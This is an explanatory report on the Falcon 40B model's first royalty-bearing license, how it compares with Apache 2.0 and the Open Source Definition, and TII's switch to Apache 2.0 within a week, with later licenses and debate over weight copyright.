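# The Falcon 40B license: royalties, the switch to Apache 2.0, and what "open" meant

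## Falcon 40B and its announcement as "open source"

Falcon 40B is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute funded by the Abu Dhabi government, announced the model as open source on 25 May 2023. TII's own license for the model required royalties on commercial revenue above a threshold. On 31 May, TII announced in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) that it was dropping the royalties and moving the model to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license.

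TII called the model open source both before and after the change, although the terms for businesses were very different. That makes the week a good test of how much anyone can learn about a model's license terms from the word "open".

### The institute and the model

TII, founded in May 2020, is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government body. It works on quantum computing, robotics and cryptography as well as AI. Its AI researchers had already built Noor, a large Arabic language model, in 2022.

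The Technology Innovation Institute (TII, 2023) first announced Falcon on 15 March 2023, describing it as a "proprietary LLM" (large language model) and recommending it to companies and governments that wanted to run a model on their own premises. Ten weeks later, TII announced the same model as "open source". In May it explained what it hoped open access would achieve, but not why it had changed its approach since March.

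The "40B" in the name stands for 40 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it produces. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) distributed the model through the website Hugging Face, where each model has a description page, or model card. According to the card, *Falcon-40B*, training began in December 2022 and took two months on 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. The training text came to one trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English web pages made up three quarters of it, web pages in other European languages made up 7%, and the rest was books, online conversations, code and technical writing. TII's later paper on the series, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), puts the computation at 2,800 petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a million billion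 operations a second for a day. TII's next and larger model, Falcon 180B, took 43,500 petaflop-days.

On the card, TII also warned that this was a "raw, pretrained model" and that most users should fine-tune it, meaning train it further on examples of their own task. If nearly every commercial product starts with a modified version of the model, the license terms for modified versions matter to a business as much as the terms for the original.

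On 29 May, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) announced that Falcon 40B ranked first on Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open language models. The leaderboard used four tests: school science questions, common-sense inference, knowledge across many subjects, and truthfulness. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) lists the models that Falcon had beaten, including the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Meta's model scores higher on a broader measure from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's *Falcon-40B* page gives Falcon 91 points and Meta's February 2023 model 102. On MMLU, the test of knowledge across subjects, it lists 57% for Falcon and 63% for Meta's model. Whether Falcon was the best open model was therefore open to dispute even at the time, but it was clearly among the strongest models that anyone could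 download. Newer models have since overtaken it, and Epoch now ranks it 229th of 248, with the top model scoring 173.

### What a model license does

A company can pay to use a language model on somebody else's servers, or it can download a model's weights and run it itself. If it runs the model itself, it can fine-tune it as it likes, and its data never has to leave its own machines. Asked about privacy in Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023), Faisal Al Bannai, the secretary general of ATRC, said that when users deploy the model themselves, "we don't have access to the data going into these platforms". The machine-learning engineer Eugene Yan gave a similar reason in *Open-LLMs*, where he wrote that he wanted his own model to fine-tune because he had legal and privacy concerns about models that third parties run.

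A company that has the file is technically able to use the model, but the license determines what the company is allowed to do with it. In the license, the owner gives others permission to copy, run, change and pass on the model, and attaches conditions to that permission. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, whatever the conditions are. Its owner can still forbid all business use, or allow it for a fee.

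"Open source" is a narrower term with an older meaning. The Open Source Initiative, a US non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria that a license has to meet. The definition grew out of guidelines for Debian, a free operating system, and its authors had programs in mind rather than AI models. Four of the criteria, as they stand in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), bear directly on Falcon:

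- Criterion 1, free redistribution. A license may not stop anyone from selling or giving away the software as part of a larger package, and may not require "a royalty or other fee for such sale".
- Criterion 5, no discrimination against persons or groups.
- Criterion 6, no discrimination against fields of endeavor. Use in a business is the definition's own first example of something that a license may not restrict. The Initiative's note on the criterion reads: "We want commercial users to join our community, not feel excluded from it."
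- Criterion 7, distribution of license. The rights go to everyone who receives the program, and nobody has to obtain an additional license first.

A royalty on commercial use conflicts with the definition even if criterion 1 is read narrowly, as covering fees for passing the software on but not charges on what a company earns by using it. Such a royalty falls only on business users, which is hard to reconcile with criterion 6. If those users must also reach a separate agreement with the owner before they start, that raises a problem under criterion 7 too.

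Apache 2.0 meets all ten. The license, reproduced in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), gives everyone a permanent, worldwide right to copy, change and distribute the work without charge or royalty. It also lets users use any of a contributor's patents that the contribution would otherwise infringe, but a user who sues anyone for patent infringement over the work loses that permission. In return, anyone who distributes the work need only include a copy of the license, mark the files they have changed and keep existing copyright and attribution notices. They may license their own modifications under different terms, so a company can fine-tune an Apache-licensed model and sell the result under a closed license.

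Share-alike licenses remove that last freedom by requiring anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same license as the original. This is compatible with open source, because criterion 3 requires a license to allow modified versions to be distributed under the original terms and does not stop an owner from insisting on those terms. The condition can still deter a business, which may have to release work it paid for on terms it did not choose.

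### What a business could download in May 2023

LLaMA, which Meta released on 24 February 2023 in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, was the usual point of comparison for other models. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explains that the company chose a noncommercial license for research and granted access case by case, to academics and to researchers in government, civil society and industry laboratories. Within about a week, somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Almost anyone could then get them, but companies still had no permission to build products on them.

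Other developers saw an opportunity, and in early May MosaicML, which Databricks later bought, released MPT-7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* reports that training took nine and a half days and cost about $200,000, and that the model matched the smallest LLaMA in quality. Its list of the model's advantages begins with "Licensed for commercial use (unlike LLaMA)". The base model had an Apache 2.0 license.

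Other open models besides MPT-7B also allowed commercial use. Yan (2023) started *Open LLMs*, a list of such models, after finding that nobody had made one. By 14 May, eleven days before the Falcon announcement, *Open LLMs* included 17 general-purpose models or model families, 14 of them wholly or partly under Apache 2.0. The largest of those 14 had 20 billion parameters. BLOOM had 176 billion, but it came under OpenRAIL-M, a license that charges no royalties but forbids specific uses. TII had claimed in March that Falcon significantly outperformed BLOOM at a fraction of the size.

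| Model | Date | Parameters | License | Business use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | April 2022 | 20 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| BLOOM | November 2022 | 176 billion | OpenRAIL-M | Yes, except for listed uses |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | Meta's research license | No |
| MPT-7B | May 2023 | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Falcon 40B at launch | May 2023 | 40 billion | TII's own license | Yes, with royalties above a revenue threshold |

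Businesses were thus limited to smaller models, because they were not allowed to use the stronger ones. Falcon 40B was twice the size of the largest Apache-licensed model on Yan's list and seemed to be as good as LLaMA. If it was also free for companies to use, it gave them a strong model they were allowed to use, which is probably why the announcement drew so much attention.

### The announcement of 25 May

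The launch release, as published by the Abu Dhabi Media Office, opens by announcing that Falcon 40B "is now open source for research and commercial use". The term "open source" appears six times, twice in quotations from officials, and the word "royalty" does not appear. Al Bannai called the step "a critical milestone in our commitment to fostering AI innovation". Ebtesam Almazrouei, the director of TII's AI unit, spoke of an "open-source release" that also included two smaller Falcon models and the web dataset used to train them.

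TII addressed the release to researchers and to small and medium-sized companies. It invited proposals for using the model in fields such as engineering, healthcare and coding, and promised to invest computing power in the best ones. VentureOne, ATRC's commercial arm, was to help turn the most innovative proposals into products. Commercial use was therefore an important part of the announcement, and these readers had good reason to care about its terms.

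TII seems to have used "open source" to mean mainly that people could download the weights and that businesses were welcome. This is an inference from its wording, since TII did not define the term. The institute wrote that it was providing the weights "as a more comprehensive open-source package", and explained that developers prefer models whose weights they can get because they can fine-tune them. This meaning would explain how TII could in good faith call a model with a royalty "open source", but it does not show that TII acted in good faith.

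TII also wrote that most language models were licensed only for non-commercial users, and that it had "taken a key stride" by admitting commercial ones. The contrast holds for LLaMA but fits poorly with Yan's list, where 17 entries already allowed commercial use. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon 40B*, a page on its website, later described the institute as the first entity in the world to open-source its model for research and commercial purposes. This is wrong, because GPT-NeoX-20B had been available under Apache 2.0 since April 2022.

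The release mentions the license only in a closing paragraph that appears in the Business Wire version but not in the Media Office's. There the Technology Innovation Institute (2023) said that the Falcon models would come under a license "built upon the principles of open-source Apache 2.0 software", one that "allows for a wide range of free use". Both claims are defensible, since TII did start from the Apache text, and research and much small-scale business use were free. But TII had changed the feature of Apache 2.0 that companies know best, which is that they never have to pay. A reader who knew Apache 2.0 and nothing else about Falcon would most likely have got the wrong idea.

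Reuters repeated the description, using "open source" in its headline and in its first sentence, which attributed the news to ATRC. It quoted the sentence about the "open-source package" and the one about non-commercial licenses, and added a remark from Al Bannai: "We wanted to contribute to the community, to accelerate the use of AI". The story does not mention Falcon's license or payment. That is not surprising in a short report on the day of the launch, but someone who read both the release and the story would still not have known about the royalty. TII did not mention it on 29 May either, when it celebrated the leaderboard result and again called the model open source.

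The information was still public for anyone who checked the model itself. Hugging Face's *Commit History* (2023) dates the model card to 25 May and shows an update "for public release" the next day. Before the switch to Apache 2.0, TII promoted Falcon near the top of the card as "the best open-source model currently available" and noted that its license allowed commercial use. The royalty appeared only near the bottom, in a short summary of the terms. TII was franker in the license file. In the introductory note to *TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0* (2023), the Technology Innovation Institute asks users to read carefully because the license is "different to other 'open source' licenses", and alerts commercial users to their duty to pay.

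## What the first license required

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) wrote its license by editing Apache 2.0, so comparing the two texts shows fairly precisely what it wanted to change. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) has nine sections, and TII's license for Falcon has eleven. It keeps those nine in the same order, alters some of them, and adds a section 5 on publicity and a section 8 on commercial use. It covered Falcon 40B, the smaller Falcon 7B, an instruction-following version of each, and two models labeled RW. The Open Source Initiative's discussion forum has a second copy of TII's introductory note and definitions, with the same wording.

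### The grant of rights

Apache's section 2 gives everyone a copyright license that is "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable". TII removed "no-charge" and "royalty-free" from its version of that section and of section 3, which covers patents. It then added a clause to each section making use free for everyone except a "Commercial User".

TII defined a commercial user as someone who had applied to use the model commercially and received permission, so a company that went ahead without asking did not count as one. Under a literal reading, such a company owed no royalty, because section 8 charges only those with permission. But skipping the application would have broken the license, and TII would have had to pursue the company for unauthorized use instead of billing it. TII can hardly have meant to reward companies for not applying, and a court might have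 read the clauses less literally.

### Permission, report, royalty

A company that wanted to use Falcon, or any derivative work, commercially first had to apply to TII in writing. The license gives a sales department's email address for applications. Even a start-up that had sold nothing had to apply, because "commercial use" included any new use with a reasonable expectation of revenue.

Section 8 has no criteria for deciding an application for commercial use and no deadline for answering one. In section 5, TII promised not to "unreasonably withhold or delay" its approval when users asked to reword a credit line, but it made no such promise about commercial use.

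If TII agreed, it set the royalty rate in its written permission. The rate was 10% unless the permission gave another figure, and the license put no ceiling on it. Every year, on the anniversary of the permission, the company had to report its attributable revenue for the previous twelve months. If that revenue was above $1 million, the company had 30 days to pay the royalty on the excess. At the default rate:

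royalty = 10% × (attributable revenue − $1 million), or nothing if attributable revenue is $1 million or less.

A company with $900,000 in attributable revenue owed no royalty, but it still needed permission and had to report. At $1.2 million, it owed 10% of the $200,000 above $1 million, or $20,000. At $3 million, it owed $200,000, or 6.7% of the revenue. Because TII charged the royalty on revenue rather than profit, it could push a business with thin margins into a loss. A company that kept 5% of its $3 million as profit would have made $150,000 before the royalty and lost $50,000 after it.

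Splitting sales between subsidiaries probably would not have lowered a company's royalties, because the license treats all companies under common control as one licensee. That definition comes unchanged from Apache 2.0, which charges no royalties.

### Which revenue counted

The royalty is easy to calculate when a company sells a chatbot that is little more than Falcon with a web page in front of it, but most commercial software is not like that. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from an accounting program and uses Falcon for one feature that answers questions about invoices. The royalty depends almost entirely on how much of the $10 million is attributable to that feature.

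| Yearly revenue | Share attributed to Falcon | Attributable revenue | Royalty at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | All | $900,000 | $0 |
| $1.2 million | All | $1.2 million | $20,000 |
| $3 million | All | $3 million | $200,000 |
| $10 million | 10% | $1 million | $0 |
| $10 million | 50% | $5 million | $400,000 |
| $10 million | All | $10 million | $900,000 |

TII gave no method for choosing among the last three rows. A company might have counted the extra sales since it added the feature, the feature's share of running time, or what customers paid for the premium version, and each would have produced a different bill. The company did its own accounting, and TII reserved no right to inspect its books, so the company's estimate would have stood unless TII disputed it. Still, the range from nothing to $900,000 is wide for a company that has to set prices in advance.

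TII used a broader test of revenue for the royalty than for permission. A use was commercial, and so needed permission, only if revenue was "directly attributable" to it. But once a company had permission, it had to report revenue attributable to the model "whether directly or indirectly".

A bank whose staff used Falcon to summarize internal documents would probably have needed no permission and owed nothing, because nobody paid for the summaries. If the bank also sold its clients a Falcon chatbot for $300,000 a year, it would have had to apply for permission, because the chatbot was a commercial use. Its yearly report would then have had to count all revenue that came even indirectly from its use of Falcon, arguably including whatever the internal summaries helped it earn. A product well below the royalty threshold could thus have exposed a much larger business to the royalty. It is unknown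 whether TII intended this, but a cautious lawyer would have noticed the risk.

### Conditions for non-commercial users

People without commercial permission could use Falcon for free, but on more restrictive terms than those of Apache 2.0. A share-alike condition required them to distribute any modified version under the unmodified Falcon license. TII defined distribution as making the work available to outside users "via any means", so a researcher who let the public try a fine-tuned Falcon on a website was distributing it, even if visitors could not download the model.

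These users also had to supply the source of whatever they distributed. Apache 2.0 defines "source" as the preferred form for making changes, such as program code and configuration files. TII extended the definition to include the datasets used to train or fine-tune a model, and it classed the trained model itself as "object" form, the equivalent of a compiled program. A university group that fine-tuned Falcon on confidential interviews and put the model online would have had to publish the interviews too, so in practice it would have kept the model private.

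TII exempted its own Falcon models from this condition in the same clause, under which they "may only be distributed in Object form". TII had announced that it was also releasing its web dataset, but the license did not require it to.

Neither condition applied to commercial users. Section 4.2 let them put their own license terms on their modifications, so they could keep a fine-tuned model closed and its training data private. Permission was therefore worth having for a company that expected to earn less than $1 million, because it required only an application and a yearly report and exempted the company from share-alike. This resembles an old software business model, in which a developer gives a program away under a share-alike license and sells exemptions to companies that want to keep their changes secret.

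The royalty also applied to versions of Falcon that other people had modified. If a volunteer published an improved version, a business that wanted to sell a product based on it had to apply to TII and pay it a royalty. The volunteer had no share in the royalty and could not waive it.

TII also defined derivative works more broadly than Apache 2.0, which covers works based on the original, such as an edited program. TII added any machine-learning model trained on outputs from Falcon "or any other Derivative Work". Developers often train one model on text generated by another. If a company had Falcon write 10,000 customer questions and trained a model of its own design on them, that model would have been a derivative of Falcon even though it contained none of Falcon's weights. Any model trained on that model's answers would have been a derivative too, and so on without limit. Any commercial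 use of such a model needed TII's permission and counted towards the royalty.

Finally, anyone who made a public statement about a derivative work, including paying customers, had to say prominently that the work "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". TII could make reasonable demands about the phrasing and prominence. Apache 2.0 has no such rule about public statements.

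### The summary on the model card

The license had eleven sections, and most people who downloaded the model would have relied instead on TII's short summary in the model card. TII later deleted this summary from the card of Falcon 7B, which was under the same license, but the wording is still visible in the edit, *Update license info to Apache 2.0*. According to the deleted lines, commercial users were exempt from royalties if their attributable revenue was below $1 million a year, and "otherwise you should enter in a commercial agreement with TII".

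The license required a company to get written permission before it started selling its product. A small company would naturally have taken the threshold of a million to mean that it could start selling and contact TII only if it came near that figure. The difference mattered most to the small and medium-sized companies that TII had addressed in its launch announcement, since few of them would have reached the threshold.

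On another point, the card was stricter than the license. TII wrote that anyone who built derivatives had to share them under the same license, but didn't mention that commercial users were exempt. The summary also omitted the 10% rate and the rule about models trained on Falcon's outputs. TII introduced the summary with the words "Broadly speaking", so it did not present the card as a substitute for the license, and it most likely summarized hastily. Alternatively, TII may never have meant to bother small companies about permission, and the card may have been closer to its real policy.

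Press coverage simplified the terms in a similar way. *Falcon Ascends*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, described them as a 10 percent "authorization fee" for users whose commercial applications earned more than $1 million. The article included the rate that the card had left out, but it wrongly linked authorization to earnings above the threshold. Companies below it needed authorization too.

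Gaps in this kind of documentation are still common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Almost all had a model card, but only 85% had an explicit license.

### The license against the Open Source Definition

The first Falcon license fails the Open Source Definition on several counts, most clearly because it required every business to get written permission from TII, which set an individual royalty rate in that permission. The permission was in effect an additional license, which criterion 7 rules out. A higher revenue threshold would not have fixed this, because even businesses that would never have owed royalties needed permission.

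The royalty fits badly with criteria 1 and 6. TII could also refuse permission for business use altogether, which weakens the defense that the license allowed such use and merely charged for it. The Open Source Initiative explains criterion 6 as a ban on "license traps" that keep open source from being used commercially, and a right of refusal is enough to do that.

Criterion 2, which requires source code, is harder to apply because it concerns computer programs. By its own definitions, TII released Falcon only in object form, without the source. Whether Falcon meets the criterion is just as unclear under Apache 2.0, because changing the license does not add training data to the release.

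### Whether copyright protects weights

TII granted a copyright license, so its power to enforce the conditions depended largely on whether copyright protects Falcon's weights. Copying the weights without permission infringes TII's rights if they are protected, but otherwise may not violate copyright law.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that US copyright probably does not protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author with creative control over the work, but developers select only the data and the method, and an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, which is arguably all that weights are. Copyright does protect compiled programs, which are also unreadable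 strings of numbers, but Henderson and Lemley distinguish them from weights because a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

The argument is persuasive, but no court has settled the matter. Chae and colleagues also consider protection unlikely, though they cite Henderson and Lemley for this, so they add little independent support. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and settings is enough to make a developer an author. Outside the United States, weights might be protected as databases, a possibility raised in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases* (2024). US law has no separate database right. TII is in Abu Dhabi, its users were around the world, and the license does not specify which country's law applies.

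The same uncertainty applies to standard open-source licenses. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no consensus on whether they can govern weights, and the Open Source Initiative, in its later definition of open-source AI, acknowledges that weights "may be free by their nature". This hardly matters to users of a model under Apache 2.0, who have permission either way, but it matters far more to an owner who wants to be paid.

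(A different dispute concerns the authors of the training texts. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, ask whether a model contains copies of the works it learned from. That question is about other people's rights against a developer, not the developer's rights against its users.)

Without copyright, TII could have relied on contract law, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts are reluctant to enforce terms that are available only through a link when users had no real notice of them. Henderson and Lemley add that some courts will not enforce a contract against copying something that copyright leaves free to copy. They also note that a model's restrictions do not automatically apply to people who obtain its outputs from someone else. A person who trains a model on Falcon's answers after finding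 them online, for example, has not agreed to the license. TII's claim over models trained on outputs was therefore probably the weakest part of the license.

TII would have had a much stronger claim to royalties from a company that had applied for and accepted written permission, because the two would then have had an ordinary agreement.

As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms of use. Meta came closest to a test in March 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted LLaMA. It gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

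The text of the Falcon license shows what TII demanded, but not whether any company applied, what rate TII offered, or whether TII turned anyone away. According to the file history of Falcon 40B (TII, 2023), TII added the license on 26 May and removed it on 31 May. The first report and the first payment were due a year after permission, so under the standard terms no royalty could have fallen due before late May 2024. By then Falcon 40B had been under Apache 2.0 for almost a year, so it is very unlikely that anyone ever paid.

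## The reaction and the change to Apache 2.0

TII dropped its license less than a week after announcing Falcon 40B, and most of the steps are recorded with dates. The fullest record is TII's *falcon-40b Commit History* (2023), the list of edits to the model's files on Hugging Face. It lists the edits in order, with the day but not the hour of each.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May | TII announces Falcon 40B as open source |
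| 26 May | TII adds the license file and the public version of the model card |
| 29 May | TII celebrates the leaderboard result; a news site reports the royalty |
| 30 May | The model card gets its first license label, "tii-falcon-llm" |
| 31 May | The label changes to "apache-2.0"; TII rewrites the card, deletes the old license file and announces the end of royalties |

### From the launch to the switch

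The earliest known press report of the royalty appeared in The Decoder on 29 May, four days after the launch. The article has since been updated and retitled *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023), but it still includes the original text. The original was mostly favorable and covered Falcon's lead over LLaMA, with a section headed "Available as open source, but commercial use can get expensive". It gave the 10% rate and the $1 million threshold, but did not make clear that TII charged only on revenue above the threshold. A company with $1.2 million in attributable revenue might have expected to owe $120,000, when it would have owed $20,000 under the license.

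Until 30 May, the model card had no license label, the line of metadata that lets people search Hugging Face for models by license. That day julien-c (2023), in *license*, proposed adding a single line with the name of TII's license. The username belongs to Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face. He gave no reason for the change, and TII's account accepted it.

On 31 May julien-c proposed changing the label to "apache-2.0", again without comment, and this time he approved the change himself. He relabeled Falcon 7B the same day. After the Falcon 40B label changed, TII rewrote that model's card and then deleted its license file. For part of that day, Falcon 40B was therefore labeled Apache 2.0 while its license file still required royalties.

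TII's announcement named only Falcon 40B, but the institute also moved its smaller Falcon models to Apache 2.0, including the research model Falcon-RW-7B. On Falcon 7B's model card, TII replaced its summary of the royalty and share-alike terms with one sentence naming Apache 2.0. It kept an earlier line claiming that Falcon outperformed "comparable open-source models", which had implied that Falcon was open source even while the royalty applied.

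### The objections and the replies

Very little dated criticism of the license from that week has been found. A limited search of Hacker News, Reddit and Hugging Face's discussion pages found no post from 25 to 31 May that attacked it, and no named researcher who did so. There may have been many such posts, but the available evidence doesn't show a public outcry.

At least one blogger took the terms calmly. *The Falcon has been released amongst the pigeons* (2023), a post from May, presents Falcon as a disruptive alternative to the big American companies. It describes the model as under "an Apache 2 license" and free for commercial use up to $1 million, with fees after that. This combines two different licenses, an easy mistake because TII had said at the launch that its own license was built on the principles of Apache 2.0.

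Critics still had good reason to object, because the label "open source" was wrong under the Open Source Definition. TII did, however, warn readers of the license that its terms were unusual.

Businesses had reason to worry about uncertainty as well as cost, because they had to wait for TII to grant permission and set a rate. Chaumond's own company, Hugging Face, later had a similar problem. In July 2023, two months after he relabeled Falcon, it put a custom license on its software for running language models to stop larger companies from hosting copies of its cloud services. Willison (2024) quotes Chaumond's conclusion in April 2024 that the experiment had failed. He said the license had not brought in new business by itself and had complicated outside contributions because of the "legal uncertainty that arises as soon as you deviate from the standard licenses". Chaumond was not writing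 about Falcon, but TII's license also deviated from the standard ones, and it affected many more users because every business had to apply.

The license burdened people who modified Falcon. On 30 May, the developer Eric Hartford uploaded Samantha-Falcon-7B, a chatbot companion based on Falcon 7B, according to Cognitive Computations' *samantha-falcon-7b Commit History* (2023). He had fine-tuned it on 6,000 conversations, which took one hour on four A100 chips. On the model's card, *Meet Samantha*, he warned that TII's license would "obligate you to pay royalties in the event you profit from the model". The warning was too broad, since TII charged nothing on the first $1 million, but a visitor who read only the card would have believed it. Hartford had to discourage potential users by warning them about a royalty he would not share in.

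Defenders of such terms have pointed out that royalties are normal elsewhere. The owners of game engines such as Unreal and CryEngine, which developers use to build video games, have long charged them. This is a fair answer to the complaint about cost, because a royalty lets a small company start without paying anything and share its income only if it succeeds. But a game studio sells a game, so it is fairly clear which revenue counts, whereas a company that used Falcon for one feature of a larger program would have had to estimate the share that came from it. The comparison also does not justify calling the license open source, because a license can charge a reasonable royalty and still not be open source.

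TII's terms were also more permissive than Meta's. A company could apply to sell a product built on Falcon, whereas LLaMA's license prohibited commercial use. This was an improvement for businesses that needed a model that strong, although they could already use smaller models such as MPT-7B for free.

### How TII explained the switch

The Technology Innovation Institute said in its statement of 31 May that it was acting "in response to global demand for inclusive access to AI". It did not mention any criticism or say who had asked for the change. It also left out the old rate, the threshold and the fact that the royalty was less than a week old.

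On 25 May, in a Twitter post quoted by Gulf Business, TII had described the model as "now open source for research and commercial use". Six days later, TII described it as "now free of royalties for commercial and research use". Research use had never required royalties. For researchers, the change removed the share-alike condition, the duty to publish their training data and the compulsory credit line, none of which TII mentioned.

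TII also overstated what Apache 2.0 provides. It wrote that users would have "access to any patent covered by the software in question", but the license covers only the contributors' patents. If another company held a patent on a technique used in Falcon, Apache 2.0 would not protect users from it. TII's first license already had almost the same patent grant, so the switch only made the grant free for commercial users too.

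The claim about security is weaker still. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) said that Apache 2.0 keeps open-source software secure and available and provides "an effective governance model". But the license provides the work "as is", without warranties, and makes users responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose and for any risk. The first Falcon license had the same disclaimer. TII may have been thinking of the Apache Software Foundation's rules for running its own projects when it mentioned governance, but using the foundation's license does not make a model one of those projects.

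The statement is more convincing when it lists practical benefits for businesses, such as faster project starts and "easier license management". The mention of license management is the closest TII came to admitting that applications and yearly reports had been a burden.

### What the change meant for users

Because TII owned Falcon, it could offer the same weights under a new license at any time. People who had downloaded the model in the previous days could use the copies they had under Apache 2.0. They could now sell products without asking TII, and train other models on Falcon's answers without giving TII a claim to the result. Nobody lost any rights, because the permissions in the first license were irrevocable, like those in Apache 2.0.

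If a company had already accepted written permission from TII, the change to Apache 2.0 would not necessarily have ended that agreement. But the company could now get the same model for free, and TII would have had trouble explaining why that company alone should pay.

TII could relicense only its own work, not the changes others had made when fine-tuning Falcon. Hartford had released Samantha under the first Falcon license, as the share-alike condition required, so in principle his changes stayed under that license until he chose another. On a strict reading, a company that wanted to sell Samantha still had to ask TII for permission, even though TII no longer required this for Falcon itself. TII was very unlikely to insist, but a cautious company would have wanted Hartford to update the license.

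Developers who started after the switch could choose Apache 2.0. In *commercial use*, a Hugging Face discussion that Hans347 started, someone asked whether a model from the OpenAssistant project was available for business use. Someone replied "Probably not", because the model derived from LLaMA, and recommended the project's newer version of Falcon 40B, which was under Apache 2.0. Under the first Falcon license, a non-commercial project would have had to pass TII's royalty terms on to everyone who used its model.

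Apache 2.0 irrevocably grants copyright permission to everyone who receives the work, so TII cannot withdraw it from people who comply with the license. If TII deleted Falcon 40B from Hugging Face, people with copies could keep using and sharing them, and anyone who received a copy from them would have the same rights.

The Apache 2.0 license on Falcon 40B does not bind TII when it releases another model. After TII published the larger Falcon 180B under more restrictive terms, a user in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* asked whether the two licenses conflicted. Another user, who added that they were not a lawyer, answered correctly that TII could license its new model as it pleased. It could not, however, revoke the license on what it had already released.

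### Old files and warnings

TII switched licenses quickly but left parts of the old one in place. In *Ambiguous License*, a discussion with TII, jdpressman pointed out that a Falcon model labeled Apache 2.0 still had a LICENSE.txt file containing the first license. TII answered "It's apache-2.0!" and promised to remove what was left of the old license that day. Without this answer, a careful reader might well have trusted the file over the label, since the file contained the terms and the label was only one line of metadata.

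TII removed the old license file, but a company may also want to see the new one. On the discussion page of TII's *falcon-7b-instruct*, the user jsaurabh asked TII to add a file with the Apache license. The user's employer, "a big financial services firm", would not clear the model for internal use without it. Falcon 40B seems to have had the same gap, because TII's history for the model lists the removal of the old license but, up to September 2023, no addition of a new one.

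Hartford last edited Samantha's card on 31 May, the day of the switch, and left the royalty warning in place. Later, maddes8cht told him in *Please change* that Falcon 7B was now under Apache 2.0, and had already corrected the license on a converted copy of Samantha. The warning still appears in a later version of Cognitive Computations' *Meet Samantha*. Hartford started another Falcon-based model on 1 June, which Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-7b Commit History* (2023) shows with an Apache 2.0 label. He seems to have moved on without correcting the older card.

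Later writers were also often careless about the first license. Bayrak (2023), in *Falcon 40b AI*, wrote on 16 June that TII had waived the royalties at the end of the previous week, a date more than a week too late. noze's *Falcon* also puts the change in June. According to *Falcon Ascends*, TII "quickly reverted to a more permissive license", but TII had no earlier permissive license to revert to, since it had called Falcon proprietary in March. On the *Falcon-7B* model card, TII still advertises commercial use "without any royalties or restrictions" and does not mention that such use was once subject to both.

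### Why TII changed its mind

TII announced the waiver six days after the launch and two days after The Decoder's report. Its reasons are unclear. No known document connects the decision to a particular critic or complaint, though criticism is the obvious explanation and would fit TII's phrase about "global demand".

Hugging Face may have played a part in the license change. Chaumond changed the label before TII edited the card, so he probably knew about the decision early. He might have argued for it, or TII might only have asked him to update the label. He could also have read the public announcement before changing the label, since the time it was published is unknown.

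There is weak evidence that TII decided late to change the license. On 30 May, the people running its account approved the label "tii-falcon-llm", which would have been pointless if they had known the license would be replaced the next day. But they may not have been the ones who made the decision.

Giving up the royalty also cost TII little in the short term, because the first payments were at least a year away. As a government-funded institute that wanted to make Abu Dhabi a leader in AI, TII may have valued wide use of its model more than the income. These reasons already applied when it launched Falcon with a royalty on 25 May, so they do not explain why it dropped the royalty six days later.

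## Later licenses and official definitions of open source

TII kept Falcon 40B under Apache 2.0 but wrote a new custom license for its next large model, Falcon 180B, released in September 2023. More custom licenses followed. TII (2024) lists them on one web page, so readers can easily check which of the May 2023 terms came back.

### Falcon 180B

TII again started from the text of Apache 2.0. This time a company could sell a product built on the model without asking permission or paying a royalty. TII also dropped the share-alike condition and its claim to models trained on Falcon's output, but kept the required credit line. However, it added two restrictions that were not in the May 2023 license.

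One concerns hosting, which means letting outside users query or fine-tune the model from their own programs through an API. A company must apply to TII in writing and get a separate license before it can offer this service. TII set no fee, no revenue threshold and no deadline for answering. Products that use the model "in the background" do not count as hosting, so a company could build Falcon 180B into its accounting program for free.

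The other restriction is an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that also covers whatever people make with the model's output. TII keeps the policy on its website, can change it at any time, and expects users to check for updates. On Hugging Face, wrh00 asked in *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0* whether this let TII revoke a license for any reason and without warning. A user in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* considered the terms "even worse than the first Falcon 40B license", because TII could ruin a successful business by adding one line to the policy.

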